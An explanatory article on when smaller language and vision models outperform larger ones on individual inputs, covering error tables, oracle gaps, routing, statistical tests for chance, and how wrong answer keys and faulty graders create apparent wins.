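# When a small model beats a large one on some inputs

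## What does it mean for a small model to beat a large one on an input?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. Developers often release language models, and vision-language models that also take images, in several sizes. The model with more parameters usually answers more questions correctly overall, but on some inputs (a question, a picture, a programming task) it is wrong and the smaller one is right. If such cases are common and someone can identify them in advance or afterwards, the two models together could do better than the larger one alone.

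### Size, cost and average accuracy

"Small" is relative. Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, found no accepted parameter count that separates small models from large ones. BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, is small compared with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is itself small compared with GPT-4. The small model of a pair is the one with fewer parameters, or the cheaper one if the parameter counts are secret.

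Even the parameter count is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model consist of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to only a few of them. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used to process one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each such layer and uses two per token, so about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active. The computation per token depends on the active count, but the memory needed depends on the total, because all the experts must be loaded. The active share can be much smaller than Mixtral's. Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le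 Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some, so a dense model can have fewer parameters in total but more active ones. In April 2026 the Qwen team at Alibaba released a dense model with 27 billion parameters and compared it with an earlier mixture-of-experts model that has 397 billion in total and 17 billion active. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives their file sizes as 55.6 and 807 gigabytes. The dense model was more accurate on coding. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* gives scores of 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The dense model is from a later generation, so better training may account for much of its advantage.

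Comparing models within one generation and family removes some of that difficulty. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared vision-language models this way in *On the Limits of Scale*. They ordered the models by total parameters, also listed the active counts, and left out closed models, whose sizes are unknown.

For closed models, the usual substitute for size is price, which gives another ranking. Providers charge per token, including the hidden tokens a reasoning model produces before its visible answer. A model with half the price per token that writes three times as many tokens costs 50% more per answer. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a finding that the model with the lower list price actually cost more in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. The model with the highest average accuracy on a given set of inputs, called the best single model, is not necessarily the largest or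 most expensive. It is the one to use if the same model must answer every input.

### Four outcomes for two models

When two models answer the same input, there are four possible outcomes: both are right, only the large one is, only the small one is, or neither is. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, arranged these outcomes in a two-by-two table for classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories. The table works equally well for language models whose answers someone can mark right or wrong. Suppose that two models answer 1,000 inputs with these results:

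| | Small model right | Small model wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large model right | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Large model wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The large model scores 90% on the 1,000 inputs and the small one 83%. The 7-point difference comes entirely from the inputs that exactly one model gets right, which number 100 for the large model and 30 for the small one. The two accuracies alone don't determine the number of small-only wins. It could be anywhere from zero, if the large model were right on everything the small one gets right, to 100, if the small model were right on every input the large one gets wrong.

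Research on software updates calls these wins negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when a new image classifier replaces an old one. It defines a negative flip as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip as the opposite. A company that replaced the small model in the table with the large one would fix 100 errors and introduce 30 new ones.

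The small model's 30 wins are fewer than we would expect if the two models' errors were independent, meaning that a failure by one didn't change the other's chance of failing. With independent errors, the small model would be right on 83% of the large model's 100 failures, the same as its accuracy on all inputs, and would have 83 wins. Its 30 wins are 36% of that number. Yan and colleagues use this ratio, the relative negative flip rate, to compare updates between models of different accuracy. The table also has 70 inputs on which both models fail. Independent errors would give only 17, because the small model is wrong on 17% of all inputs.

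The error correlation expresses this tendency to fail together as one number. Write *a* for the count of inputs on which both models are right, *b* for large-only wins, *c* for small-only wins and *d* for shared failures. The formula in Kuncheva and Whitaker is then:

ρ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

For the example:

ρ = (800 × 70 − 100 × 30) / √(900 × 100 × 830 × 170) ≈ 0.47

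A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and a negative correlation means that the models tend to fail on different inputs. A correlation of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs, which is possible only if their accuracies are equal. With accuracies of 90% and 83%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.74, which it reaches when the small model never beats the large one. The figure of 0.47 is realistic for current models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation for every pair among 15 models and found averages of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one.

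### The oracle and the oracle gap

An oracle is an imaginary chooser that sees which answers are correct and picks a correct one whenever there is one. No method of choosing between the two models' answers can score higher. In the example the oracle is right on 800 + 100 + 30 = 930 inputs, or 93%. The oracle gap is the oracle's accuracy minus that of the best single model, here 93 − 90 = 3 points. The oracle fails only where every model fails, so its accuracy is 100% minus the all-wrong rate, here 100 − 7 = 93%.

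The 3 points are the small model's 30 wins, and the same reasoning holds for any number of models. Whenever the best single model is right, so is the oracle. The oracle can gain only on inputs where the best model is wrong and at least one other is right. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, state this as a general identity:

oracle gap = rate at which the best single model is wrong and some other model is right

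Chen calculates the same gap by subtracting the all-wrong rate from the best model's error rate, which gives 10% − 7% = 3 points in the example. On the harder of Chen's two tests, the best of the 15 models was wrong on 15% of the questions and all 15 were wrong on 3%, so the oracle gap was 12 points.

With three or more models, adding up each model's wins over the best one can overstate the oracle gap, because those wins may overlap. Suppose a third model is right on 40 of the large model's 100 failures, and the small model is also right on 25 of those 40. The third model then adds 15 inputs to the small model's 30, and the gap rises to 4.5 points, not 7.

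Error correlations between pairs of models do not determine the all-wrong rate either, as Chen proves for pools of three or more models. Suppose three models are tested on four inputs. In the first case, all three models fail on one input, and a different single model fails on each of the other three. Each model then fails on two inputs, and each pair fails together on one, as independence would predict. In the second case, a different pair of models fails on each of three inputs, and no model fails on the fourth. Each model still fails on two inputs and each pair on one, so the accuracies and correlations are the same, but the all-wrong rate is zero instead of 25%.

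### A win, a better chance and a better average

A small-only win is based on one answer from each model, so it doesn't show that the small model is better at that input. Language models commonly choose each next token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A model's success probability on an input is its chance of answering correctly, over repeated answers or repeated training runs. If the large model's success probability on an input is 0.8 and the small model's is 0.6, and each answers once and independently, the small model is the only one to answer correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

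This kind of chance could produce all of the small model's wins in the table. If 250 of the 1,000 inputs are like the one just described, they yield on average 250 × 0.12 = 30 small-only wins, along with 120 inputs that both models get right, 80 that only the large one gets right and 20 that neither does. If the results on the other 750 inputs never vary, with both models right on 680, only the large one right on 20 and neither right on 50, the expected totals equal those in the table, even though the small model doesn't have the higher success probability on any input. A different pair of models, in which the small one is always right and the large one always wrong on 30 particular inputs, could give the same table.

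In the first case, no choice made from the input alone could improve on sending every input to the large model, even if every success probability were known. In the second, a rule that recognised the 30 inputs could gain the full 3 points. Telling the two cases apart takes repeated answers or other statistical checks.

Turning off the random choice of tokens does not remove all chance. Saxena and colleagues had each model take its most probable token at every step, so in principle it would give the same answer every time. But a model's parameters also depend on chance in training, such as the random numbers from which it starts. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in this starting point. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If the differences split evenly, each copy beats the other on 5.2%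 of images, even though they are the same size.

A small model has a higher average than a large one on a whole task only if it has more wins across the task. In the example it has fewer, 30 against 100. Researchers call it inverse scaling when accuracy on a task falls as models get larger. Saxena and colleagues found a clear instance in InternVL3.5, a family of vision-language models, on the 132 Forensic Detection questions of a visual perception test called BLINK. A dense model with 2 billion parameters was right on 30 questions that a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters got wrong, and the larger model had no wins. (The larger model has only 3 billion active parameters, so by that count the two are close in size.) Here the small model is the best single model, and the oracle gap is zero despite its 30 wins, because choosing between the models question by question would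 be no more accurate than using the small model for the whole task.

If the small model's true average on a task is higher than the large model's, its success probability must be higher on at least some of the inputs. But a model can be more likely to succeed on a few inputs and still be worse overall.

### Votes, routers and cascades

Real systems have no oracle and must choose between answers some other way. A vote runs every model on every input and returns the answer that most of them give, sometimes with more weight for the better models. A router picks one model for each input before any model has answered, so the only computation is the routing decision and that model's run. A cascade always runs the small model first, and runs the large one too if the first answer looks unreliable.

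All three return an answer that one of the models gave, so none can be more accurate than the oracle. With the two models in the table, any such method will score at least 80%, the share of inputs both models get right, and at most 93%, the share at least one gets right. Picking at random on the 130 inputs where exactly one model is right would give 86.5%, which is better than the small model but worse than the large one. To improve on the large model alone, a method has to pick correctly on more than 100 of the 130.

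## How can a real advantage be told from chance?

A single round of answers cannot show whether a small model's wins come from higher success probabilities or from luck. Luck can also produce a large oracle gap, because the oracle selects the lucky answers from every model and discards the unlucky ones.

### What luck alone can produce

Suppose two copies of the same model each have a 50% chance of being right on every input, independently of each other. Both are wrong on 25% of inputs (0.5 × 0.5), so at least one is right on 75%. Each copy alone scores 50%, so the oracle gap is 25 points. But neither copy is more likely than the other to be right on any given input, so a router that picks one before they answer will score 50% on average, whatever rule it uses.

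For *M* independent models, each with success probability *p*, the oracle's accuracy is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. On multiple-choice tests, this accuracy rises quickly as models are added. If eight models guess independently among four options, all of them are wrong with probability 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10, so the oracle is right about 90% of the time even though each model is right only 25% of the time.

The natural remedy is to ask each model the same question many times, estimate its success probability, and have the oracle choose the model with the highest estimate. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose five copies of a model each answer an input 16 times, and the true success probability is again 50%. By chance, the best of the five will average 10.3 correct answers out of 16, or 64%. An analyst who trusted that figure would report a 14-point advantage for choosing the right copy. With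 64 answers per copy, the best estimate would still average about 57%.

Any estimate contains some error, and picking the highest of several estimates favours those whose errors happen to be positive. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It grows with more models and shrinks with more answers. One common way to deal with it is to work out how large a gap chance would produce in the same data if the models did not really differ. Another is to choose the model on one set of answers and score it on a fresh set.

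### Repeating the training

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) used the first approach to test whether larger models are better on every input. They trained BERT in five sizes, from Mini, which has 4 layers and represents each token with 256 numbers, to Large, which has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token.

The researchers pretrained each model on general text, then finetuned it on a particular task. Both stages involve random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. For each model size, the researchers pretrained with 10 seeds and finetuned each pretrained model with 5 more, which gave 50 models per size and task. In the main task, MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two tasks were judging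 whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

Comparing one model of each size would have been misleading. Base, the second-largest size, was right and Large was wrong on 4.5% of MNLI inputs, while Large was right and Base was wrong on 7%. But two Base models that differed only in their finetuning seed disagreed on about 8% of inputs, though their overall accuracies were within 0.1 points. If those disagreements split evenly, each model would beat the other on up to 4% of inputs, almost as often as Base beat Large. Base models that also differed in their pretraining seed disagreed on 10% to 11% of inputs.

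For each input, Zhong and colleagues estimated each size's probability of success as the share of the 50 models of that size that were right. These estimates still contain some error, so they built a baseline to measure it. They split the 10 pretrained models of each size in half and formed two groups, each with five small models and five large ones. The groups have the same expected accuracy on every input, so any difference between them is due to chance.

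This comparison leads to a lower bound on how often the smaller size is really better. Choose a threshold *t*, such as 0.4. Let *R*(*t*) be the share of inputs on which the small models' estimated success probability exceeds the large models' by at least *t*, and let *B*(*t*) be the share on which the first mixed group exceeds the second by at least *t*. If all the runs are independent, then for any *t*:

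share of inputs where the small size is truly better ≥ expected value of *R*(*t*) − *B*(*t*)

The proof works one input at a time. If the small size is truly better on an input, that input adds one to the left-hand side and at most one to the right, so the inequality holds. If the large size is at least as good, the input cannot raise the right-hand side on average. Suppose the success probabilities are 0.8 for the large size and 0.6 for the small. In the real comparison, the small models are expected to score 0.2 lower, so they are unlikely to score 0.4 higher by chance. In the mixed comparison, the two groups have the same expected score, so a lead of 0.4 is more likely. Such an input therefore adds at least as much to *B*(*t*) as to *R*(*t*) on average. Summing over all the inputs gives the bound.

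The formula gave a lower bound of 6% for Mini against Large on MNLI when applied to all 50 models per size. But the five models finetuned from each pretrained model are not independent, so the theorem can fail. The researchers therefore combined each set of five into one prediction, leaving 10 independent predictions per size. At a threshold of 0.4, Mini was ahead on 4.22% of inputs. Subtracting the mixed baseline's 0.35% leaves at least 3.87% on which Mini is truly better. Choosing the threshold that gives the highest bound inflates the bound by about a tenth, according to the researchers' simulations.

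Across the three tasks, Large was 2–10 points more accurate than Mini on average (about 10 on MNLI), but it was worse on at least 1–4% of inputs. On MNLI, the method found that Large was worse than Base on at least 1.2% of inputs, compared with 4.5% when a single pair of models was used. The other 3.3 points may not all be due to chance, because the method gives only a minimum and small advantages are hard to detect.

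A more familiar method is to test each input separately and then correct for the number of tests. With 10 pretrained models per size, this detected an advantage on 1.9% of inputs for Mini over Large and on none for Base over Large. The method is weak because a single input provides little evidence. With two models per size, even if both small models are right and both large ones are wrong, chance alone would produce a split that favourable to the small size one time in six. The mixed baseline uses all the inputs together. On most of them every model of both sizes agrees, so large chance differences are rare, and two pretrained models per size were enough to show that some real advantages exist.

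### Were the small models' wins correctly labelled?

A small model could also look better because the answer key is wrong. To check this, Zhong and colleagues took the inputs where Mini's estimated success probability exceeded Large's by at least 0.9, so Mini was almost always right and Large almost always wrong. The first author judged the answer key on 100 inputs per task, drawn at random from this group and from the rest of the data, without knowing which group each input came from.

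| Task and group | Label correct | Label defensible | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI, Mini far better | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MNLI, other inputs | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| SST-2, Mini far better | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2, other inputs | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| QQP, Mini far better | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP, other inputs | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Wrong and debatable labels were more common among inputs where Mini did far better, but on every task most of the labels were correct. One correctly labelled MNLI pair was "Impossible" and "Cannot be done", where the first implies the second. Another input defined an interest rate as the total amount of money borrowed, and was wrongly labelled as correct. Even after the researchers allowed for wrong labels, Mini was better on more inputs than chance could explain. The second author repeated the exercise with similar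 results. Neither author could find a pattern by reading the correctly labelled inputs.

On inputs where Medium, the middle size, improved on Mini, Large also tended to improve on Medium. The correlation was weak, between 0.03 and 0.33 among inputs of similar difficulty for Medium, but it suggests that the effect of size on a given input is partly systematic.

### Which kind of chance matters?

Zhong and colleagues averaged over training runs because they wanted to know whether larger models tend to be worse on certain inputs. But for someone choosing between two finished models, if an accident of training made one of them fail on an input, that failure is a stable property of the model, and a router could in principle learn to avoid it. The remaining randomness is in the answers, which vary when a model picks its tokens at random.

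Developers often train routers on a record of which model answered each question correctly. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* points out that such records often come from a single run, and that a different random draw or a rewording of the question can change the result. The small model may look suitable for a question only because it happened to answer correctly in that run.

### Dealing the answers again

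Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, developed two tests for this kind of luck. They started with models that had little reason to specialise. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each of the five models then answered each of 240 new problems 16 times. Their average success rates ranged only from 35.5% to 37.6%.

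The researchers counted a problem as within a model's reach if the model's success probability was at least 10%, which with 16 answers means at least two correct. By this measure, some model in the pool could reach 27 more problems than the best single model could, an oracle gap of 0.113, or 11.3 points. To find out how much of this was chance, they used a procedure they call a re-deal:

1. For each problem, put the 80 results from the five models (16 right-or-wrong marks each) into one pile.
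2. Shuffle the pile and deal it back into five groups of 16, as if each group came from one model.
3. Calculate the oracle gap for the re-dealt data.
4. Repeat the process 2,000 times to see what range of gaps chance produces.

Randomly re-dealing the answers to each problem among the models keeps the total number of correct answers the same but removes any connection between a model and the problems it is good at. Suppose 10 of the 80 answers to a problem are correct, an average of two per model. In about half of all re-deals, at least one model is dealt four or more correct answers. Four correct answers from a real model on such a problem is therefore an ordinary result, even though it may look like specialization.

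The re-dealt gaps averaged 0.096, or about 23 problems, so chance alone could reproduce most of the observed 0.113. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 7.4% of the re-deals, so the real gap misses the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. In a separate check, the researchers chose the models using half of the answers and scored them on the other half. The gap fell to 0.020, which also suggests that much of it was due to chance.

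The re-deal assumes that all the models are equally likely to solve any given problem. That is reasonable for five copies trained in the same way but not for a small model and a large one. The second test, called margin-preserving, therefore also keeps each model's total number of correct answers. It takes a correct answer from model A and gives it to model B on one problem, then does the reverse on another. The underlying assumption is that each model's chance of success depends only on the difficulty of the problem and the overall quality of the model:

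log[*q* / (1 − *q*)] = problem term + model term

Here *q* is the model's probability of success on the problem. A specialist breaks this rule by doing better on some problems than its overall quality and their difficulty would predict. For the five copies, the test gave nearly the same result as the re-deal, with an average chance gap of 0.095.

The tests gave different results when the researchers added five models with 3 billion parameters, which had an average success rate of 24%, compared with 37% for the larger ones. The oracle gap in this mixed pool was 0.150. In simulations that preserved each model's total number of correct answers, chance produced an average gap of only 0.103, and fewer than one in 1,000 simulated gaps were as large as the real one. Re-deals averaged 0.148, which made the real gap look like chance, because re-dealing moved many of the large models' correct answers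 to the small ones and created a pool of ten equally good models.

So the small and large models in this pool did seem to have different strengths, but the routers the researchers trained gained nothing over the best single model. Another router still might, since, as Shihab and colleagues note, a failed router is evidence only about the kind of rule and the information it used.

### What these tests can miss

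A result that chance could have produced may still reflect a real advantage. Cakiroglu and colleagues added specialists to the data to measure how often their tests would detect them. When they moved one correct answer per problem to a designated specialist, the re-deal test detected the change in 65% of trials and the margin-preserving test in 70%. When they moved two, both tests detected it in every trial.

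More diffuse differences were harder to detect. When every model had slightly different strengths and the true oracle gap was about 0.05, each test detected it only half the time. With 64 answers per model, the tests detected it 90% of the time, but they still usually missed a true gap of 0.02.

Subtracting the chance average (0.096) from the real pool's estimated gap (0.113) gives 0.017, but this is also not a sound estimate of the true gap. In simulations with 16 answers per model and true gaps of at least 0.02, this subtraction recovered only 14–35% of the true gap. One simulated pool with a true gap of 0.070 had the same estimated gap as the real pool, 0.113, but subtracting its chance average left only 0.013.

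A true gap as large as 0.070 is unlikely for the five copies. When the researchers collected 64 new answers from each model, the estimated gap fell from 0.113 to 0.058, and chance accounted for 0.047 of that. When they used half of the new answers for choosing and the other half for scoring, the gap was only 0.003. A small real advantage is still possible.

The tests did detect clear specialisation when the researchers created it by training models for longer on different material. They trained one copy on geometry problems and another on MathVista, a broader set of mathematical questions with images. After 500 training steps, the gap between the two was 0.045, close to the chance averages of 0.041 and 0.038 from the two tests. After 1,500 steps on more problems, with more adjustable parameters, each model was better on its own kind of question. The gap had grown only slightly, to 0.054,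 but the chance averages were now 0.032 and 0.028, so much more of the gap was real.

### Larger gaps between different models

Results differ for pools of unrelated models. In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026), Teng-Ruei Chen analysed 11 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from several families. (This is a different Chen from the one whose error correlations appear in the previous section.) Each model had answered every question 30 times. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science).

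The analysis compares the oracle with a perfect router, which is given every model's success probability on every input but must pick a model before any of them answers. The perfect router's accuracy is the one-model ceiling, the highest accuracy any router could reach.

| | Best single model | One-model ceiling | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
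| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is the part of the oracle gap that depends on lucky answers, which no router could obtain. It is 0.4 points on GSM8K (about 12% of the gap), 3.5 on MATH-500 (about 41%) and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (about 14%). The rest of the gap, between 59% and 88%, comes from questions on which another model has a higher estimated success probability than the best single model.

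The lucky part has a simple formula. If *p** is the highest success probability on an input, then with independent answers:

lucky part = (1 − *p**) × probability that at least one other model is right

For the two models in the earlier example, with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the lucky part is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It is zero whenever one model is certain to be right, which was usually the case in these data. On 485 of the 500 GSM8K questions, at least one model got all 30 answers right. The lucky part was above zero on only 13 GSM8K questions, where it averaged 14 points, and 113 MATH-500 questions, where it averaged 16 points.

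These calculations assume that chance affects each model independently. Without that assumption, the success probabilities don't determine the oracle's accuracy. If two models each had a 50% chance of success, the oracle would score 50% if they always succeeded and failed together, and 100% if one succeeded whenever the other failed. The assumption made little difference here. When Teng-Ruei Chen matched the models' first answers with each other, then their second answers, and so on, the oracle's accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points.

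The winner's curse is a bigger concern, because the one-model ceiling uses the highest of 11 estimates on each question. This probably makes the ceiling too high and the lucky part too low. With only one answer per model, the ceiling and the oracle would be identical, and none of the gap would be attributed to luck. On MATH-500, the lucky part averaged 2.4 points with five answers per model, 3.0 with ten and 3.5 with all 30. It was still rising slightly at 30 answers, so the true share of luck may be somewhat above 41%.

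*The Routing Plateau* (2026) also found that the oracle accuracy of a pool of nine models stayed close to its original 0.827 when the majority of ten repeated answers replaced each model's single answer.

### When the answers themselves vary more

The gaps between different models are not always mostly reproducible. *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026) covers 16 configurations of models, from seven families, that generate short videos from written prompts. The most expensive configuration costs 121 times as much per clip as the cheapest. Wang calibrated an automatic score to human preferences and used it to measure each clip's quality.

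To separate real differences from luck, Wang generated clips for 150 prompts with four of the configurations, using more than one seed. Picking the best clip for each prompt gave an average score 0.426 higher than that of the best single configuration. When Wang picked the configuration for each prompt using one seed and scored it using another, the advantage fell to 0.199. About 47% of the original advantage was therefore reproducible, and the rest came from random variation between seeds.

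Reusing a seed can also make a router look better than it is. The seed sets the random noise from which a video generator starts, so if every prompt has the same seed, a model starts every clip from the same noise. A router can then learn which models happen to do well with that noise. When Wang tested a router on new prompts with the seed from its training, the router gained 0.224 over the best method that ignored the prompt. On clips with a separate seed for each prompt, the gain was 0.155.

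Most of the difference between these studies comes from how much the models' success probabilities differ on the same input and how much one model's results vary between attempts. The five copies in Cakiroglu and colleagues' first pool had nearly the same strengths and sampled answers with high randomness on problems they usually got wrong, so almost any difference between them on a given problem was likely to be luck. Teng-Ruei Chen's models came from different developers, had very different abilities, and sampled with little randomness, so their results were much more consistent. The video generators also differed from each other, but changing the seed could affect a clip's quality about as much as changing the model.

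Even a reproducible difference may be hard to predict. Wang applied the same methods to existing ratings of 12 closed video models and found almost no specialisation that the prompt could predict. Each of those models had only one setting, unlike the 16 configurations. Wang suggests that much of the predictable difference in the larger benchmark comes from knowing which prompts a cheap setting can handle, rather than which company's model is best.

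Lucky results can still be useful if a judge can pick them out afterwards. Four clips from a 1.3-billion-parameter model cost $0.296 to generate and judge, almost the same as one clip from a 14-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, at $0.298. When a separate model picked the best of the four, the small model's average score was 0.001, compared with −0.105 for the large one. This advantage comes from trying several times and does not require the small model to be better at any particular prompt. A fair test of combining two models should therefore also measure how well one model does with the same number of attempts.

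### Luck that repeats

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes lucky guesses only if the guesses vary between attempts. Suppose a model has no information about the answer to a multiple-choice question but always picks option B. If B is correct, the model will be right 30 times out of 30 and appear to have a success probability of 100%. With eleven models that each make independent fixed guesses, at least one would be right on 96% of four-option questions, however many times the questions were repeated.

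This makes the 32-point difference between the best model and the one-model ceiling on GPQA-Diamond hard to interpret. Some of it may reflect knowledge one model has and others lack, and some may come from models guessing the same option every time. Changing the order of the options between attempts would help separate the two, because a model that knows the answer should still choose it after it moves. Repeating the test also doesn't remove grading errors, since a wrong answer key will mark the same wrong answer correct every time.

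## Do wrong answer keys and faulty grading create the small model's wins?

Wrong answer keys and faulty grading create some of the small model's wins. A grader compares each response with a stored answer, called the key. A mistake in the key or in the comparison can make the grader mark the large model's correct answer wrong. Cases where only the small model is marked correct are rare, so a few such mistakes can account for a large share of them.

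### How a wrong key punishes the better model

GSM8K, the school mathematics test, has a question about two friends who play each other twice at basketball. Sasha scores 14 points in the first game and Julie scores 4 fewer, which is 10. In the second game Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie's 10, which is 4. Sasha's total is therefore 18, but Land and Bikel (2026) report in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the answer key gives 14. With this key, a model that stops after the first game scores higher on the question than one that solves it correctly.

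Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 keys in the first section's example are wrong in this way. On 26 of those questions both models give the true answer. On 10, the large model gives the true answer and the small one makes the same mistake as the key. On the last 4, both models make some other mistake. The grader then records 10 small-only wins and 30 shared failures on these questions. Correcting the keys changes the totals as follows:

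| | Original keys | Corrected keys |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 800 | 826 |
| Only the large model right | 100 | 110 |
| Only the small model right | 30 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 44 |
| Large model's accuracy | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| Small model's accuracy | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| Oracle gap | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |

Only 4% of the answer keys are wrong, but they produce a third of the small model's wins. They also make the two models look more alike than they are. Correcting the keys lowers the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.39, because both models had correctly answered 26 of the questions marked as shared failures.

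Some wrong answer keys favour neither model. Another GSM8K question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150, which would be right if one of them ate only one apple a day. In a multiple-choice version of the test, 240 is not among the options.

### Larger models can also repeat the key's mistakes

Wrong keys sometimes help the larger model instead. In image classification, the key is a label, such as the name of an animal. People or programs labelled the training and test images in much the same way, so a model can learn the labellers' habitual mistakes.

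Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, about the same rate as the small-only wins in the example. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000 images.

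The researchers then compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs that the workers had agreed to relabel. With the original labels, a large classifier called NASNet ranked first and the much smaller ResNet-18 ranked last. With the corrected labels, NASNet fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first. The large models had matched the wrong labels more often. They may have fitted the labellers' mistakes more closely in training, or researchers may have chosen their designs because they scored well on this test.

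These photographs made up only 2.9% of the test images with a clear label, so correcting them left the overall ranking of the classifiers largely unchanged. To simulate a noisier test, Northcutt and colleagues recalculated each model's accuracy as they removed correctly labelled images. Once the mislabelled images reached about 9% of the total, the 18-layer ResNet-18 overtook the 50-layer ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones.

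The selection of images may exaggerate this reversal. A ResNet-50's predictions flagged the ImageNet photographs, and the only correction workers could confirm was the label it predicted. This favours classifiers that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 rose to second place.

Developers usually try to keep a benchmark's answer keys out of a language model's training data, but a model can still learn the benchmark's mistakes. Land and Bikel found a likely case in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that scores other models' responses). It agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. The responses alone aren't enough to determine which happened. Either way, this 8-billion-parameter model gained points by matching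 wrong keys on items where better judges lost points.

### Questions that stronger models fail more often

Checking thousands of keys by hand is slow, so researchers use the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to decide which questions to check first. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, used this version:

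probability of a correct answer = λ / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's skill, β is the question's difficulty, and λ is the highest probability of success that the question allows. The question's discrimination, γ, measures how sharply success depends on skill. For example, if λ, β and γ are all 1, a large model with skill 2 succeeds 73% of the time and a small one with skill 0 succeeds 27% of the time. If γ is −1 instead, the percentages swap. When discrimination is negative, stronger models fail the question more often.

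Rodriguez and colleagues fitted the formula to the answers of 161 systems on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with 11,873 questions. They then checked 60 questions by hand, ten from each of six groups. Flawed and wrong questions were much more common among the ten with the most negative discrimination than among the ten with the highest. But the questions were difficult to judge. Agreement among three of the researchers was only 0.344, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

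A question that small models really answer better also has negative discrimination. Deleting every question with negative discrimination would therefore remove the real wins that a study of small models is meant to find. The statistic is only useful for choosing which questions a person should read.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method on nine benchmarks. If one general ability explains the scores, a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get the others right. The researchers therefore looked for questions whose results correlated weakly or negatively with results on the rest. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them.

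One flawed prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test, asked in heavy slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company, to test whether the model would write a negative stereotype of a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird scored better, so a weaker grasp of English led to a win without any error in an answer key.

On GSM8K, the grader caused more problems than the answer keys. It took the last number in a response as the answer and compared its form as well as its value, so on one question it marked "$7" right and "$7.00" wrong. Truong and colleagues found problems with about 30 of the first 100 questions, and about 28 of those were grading problems. Correcting such flaws moved DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from third from the bottom of the benchmark's ranking to second from the top.

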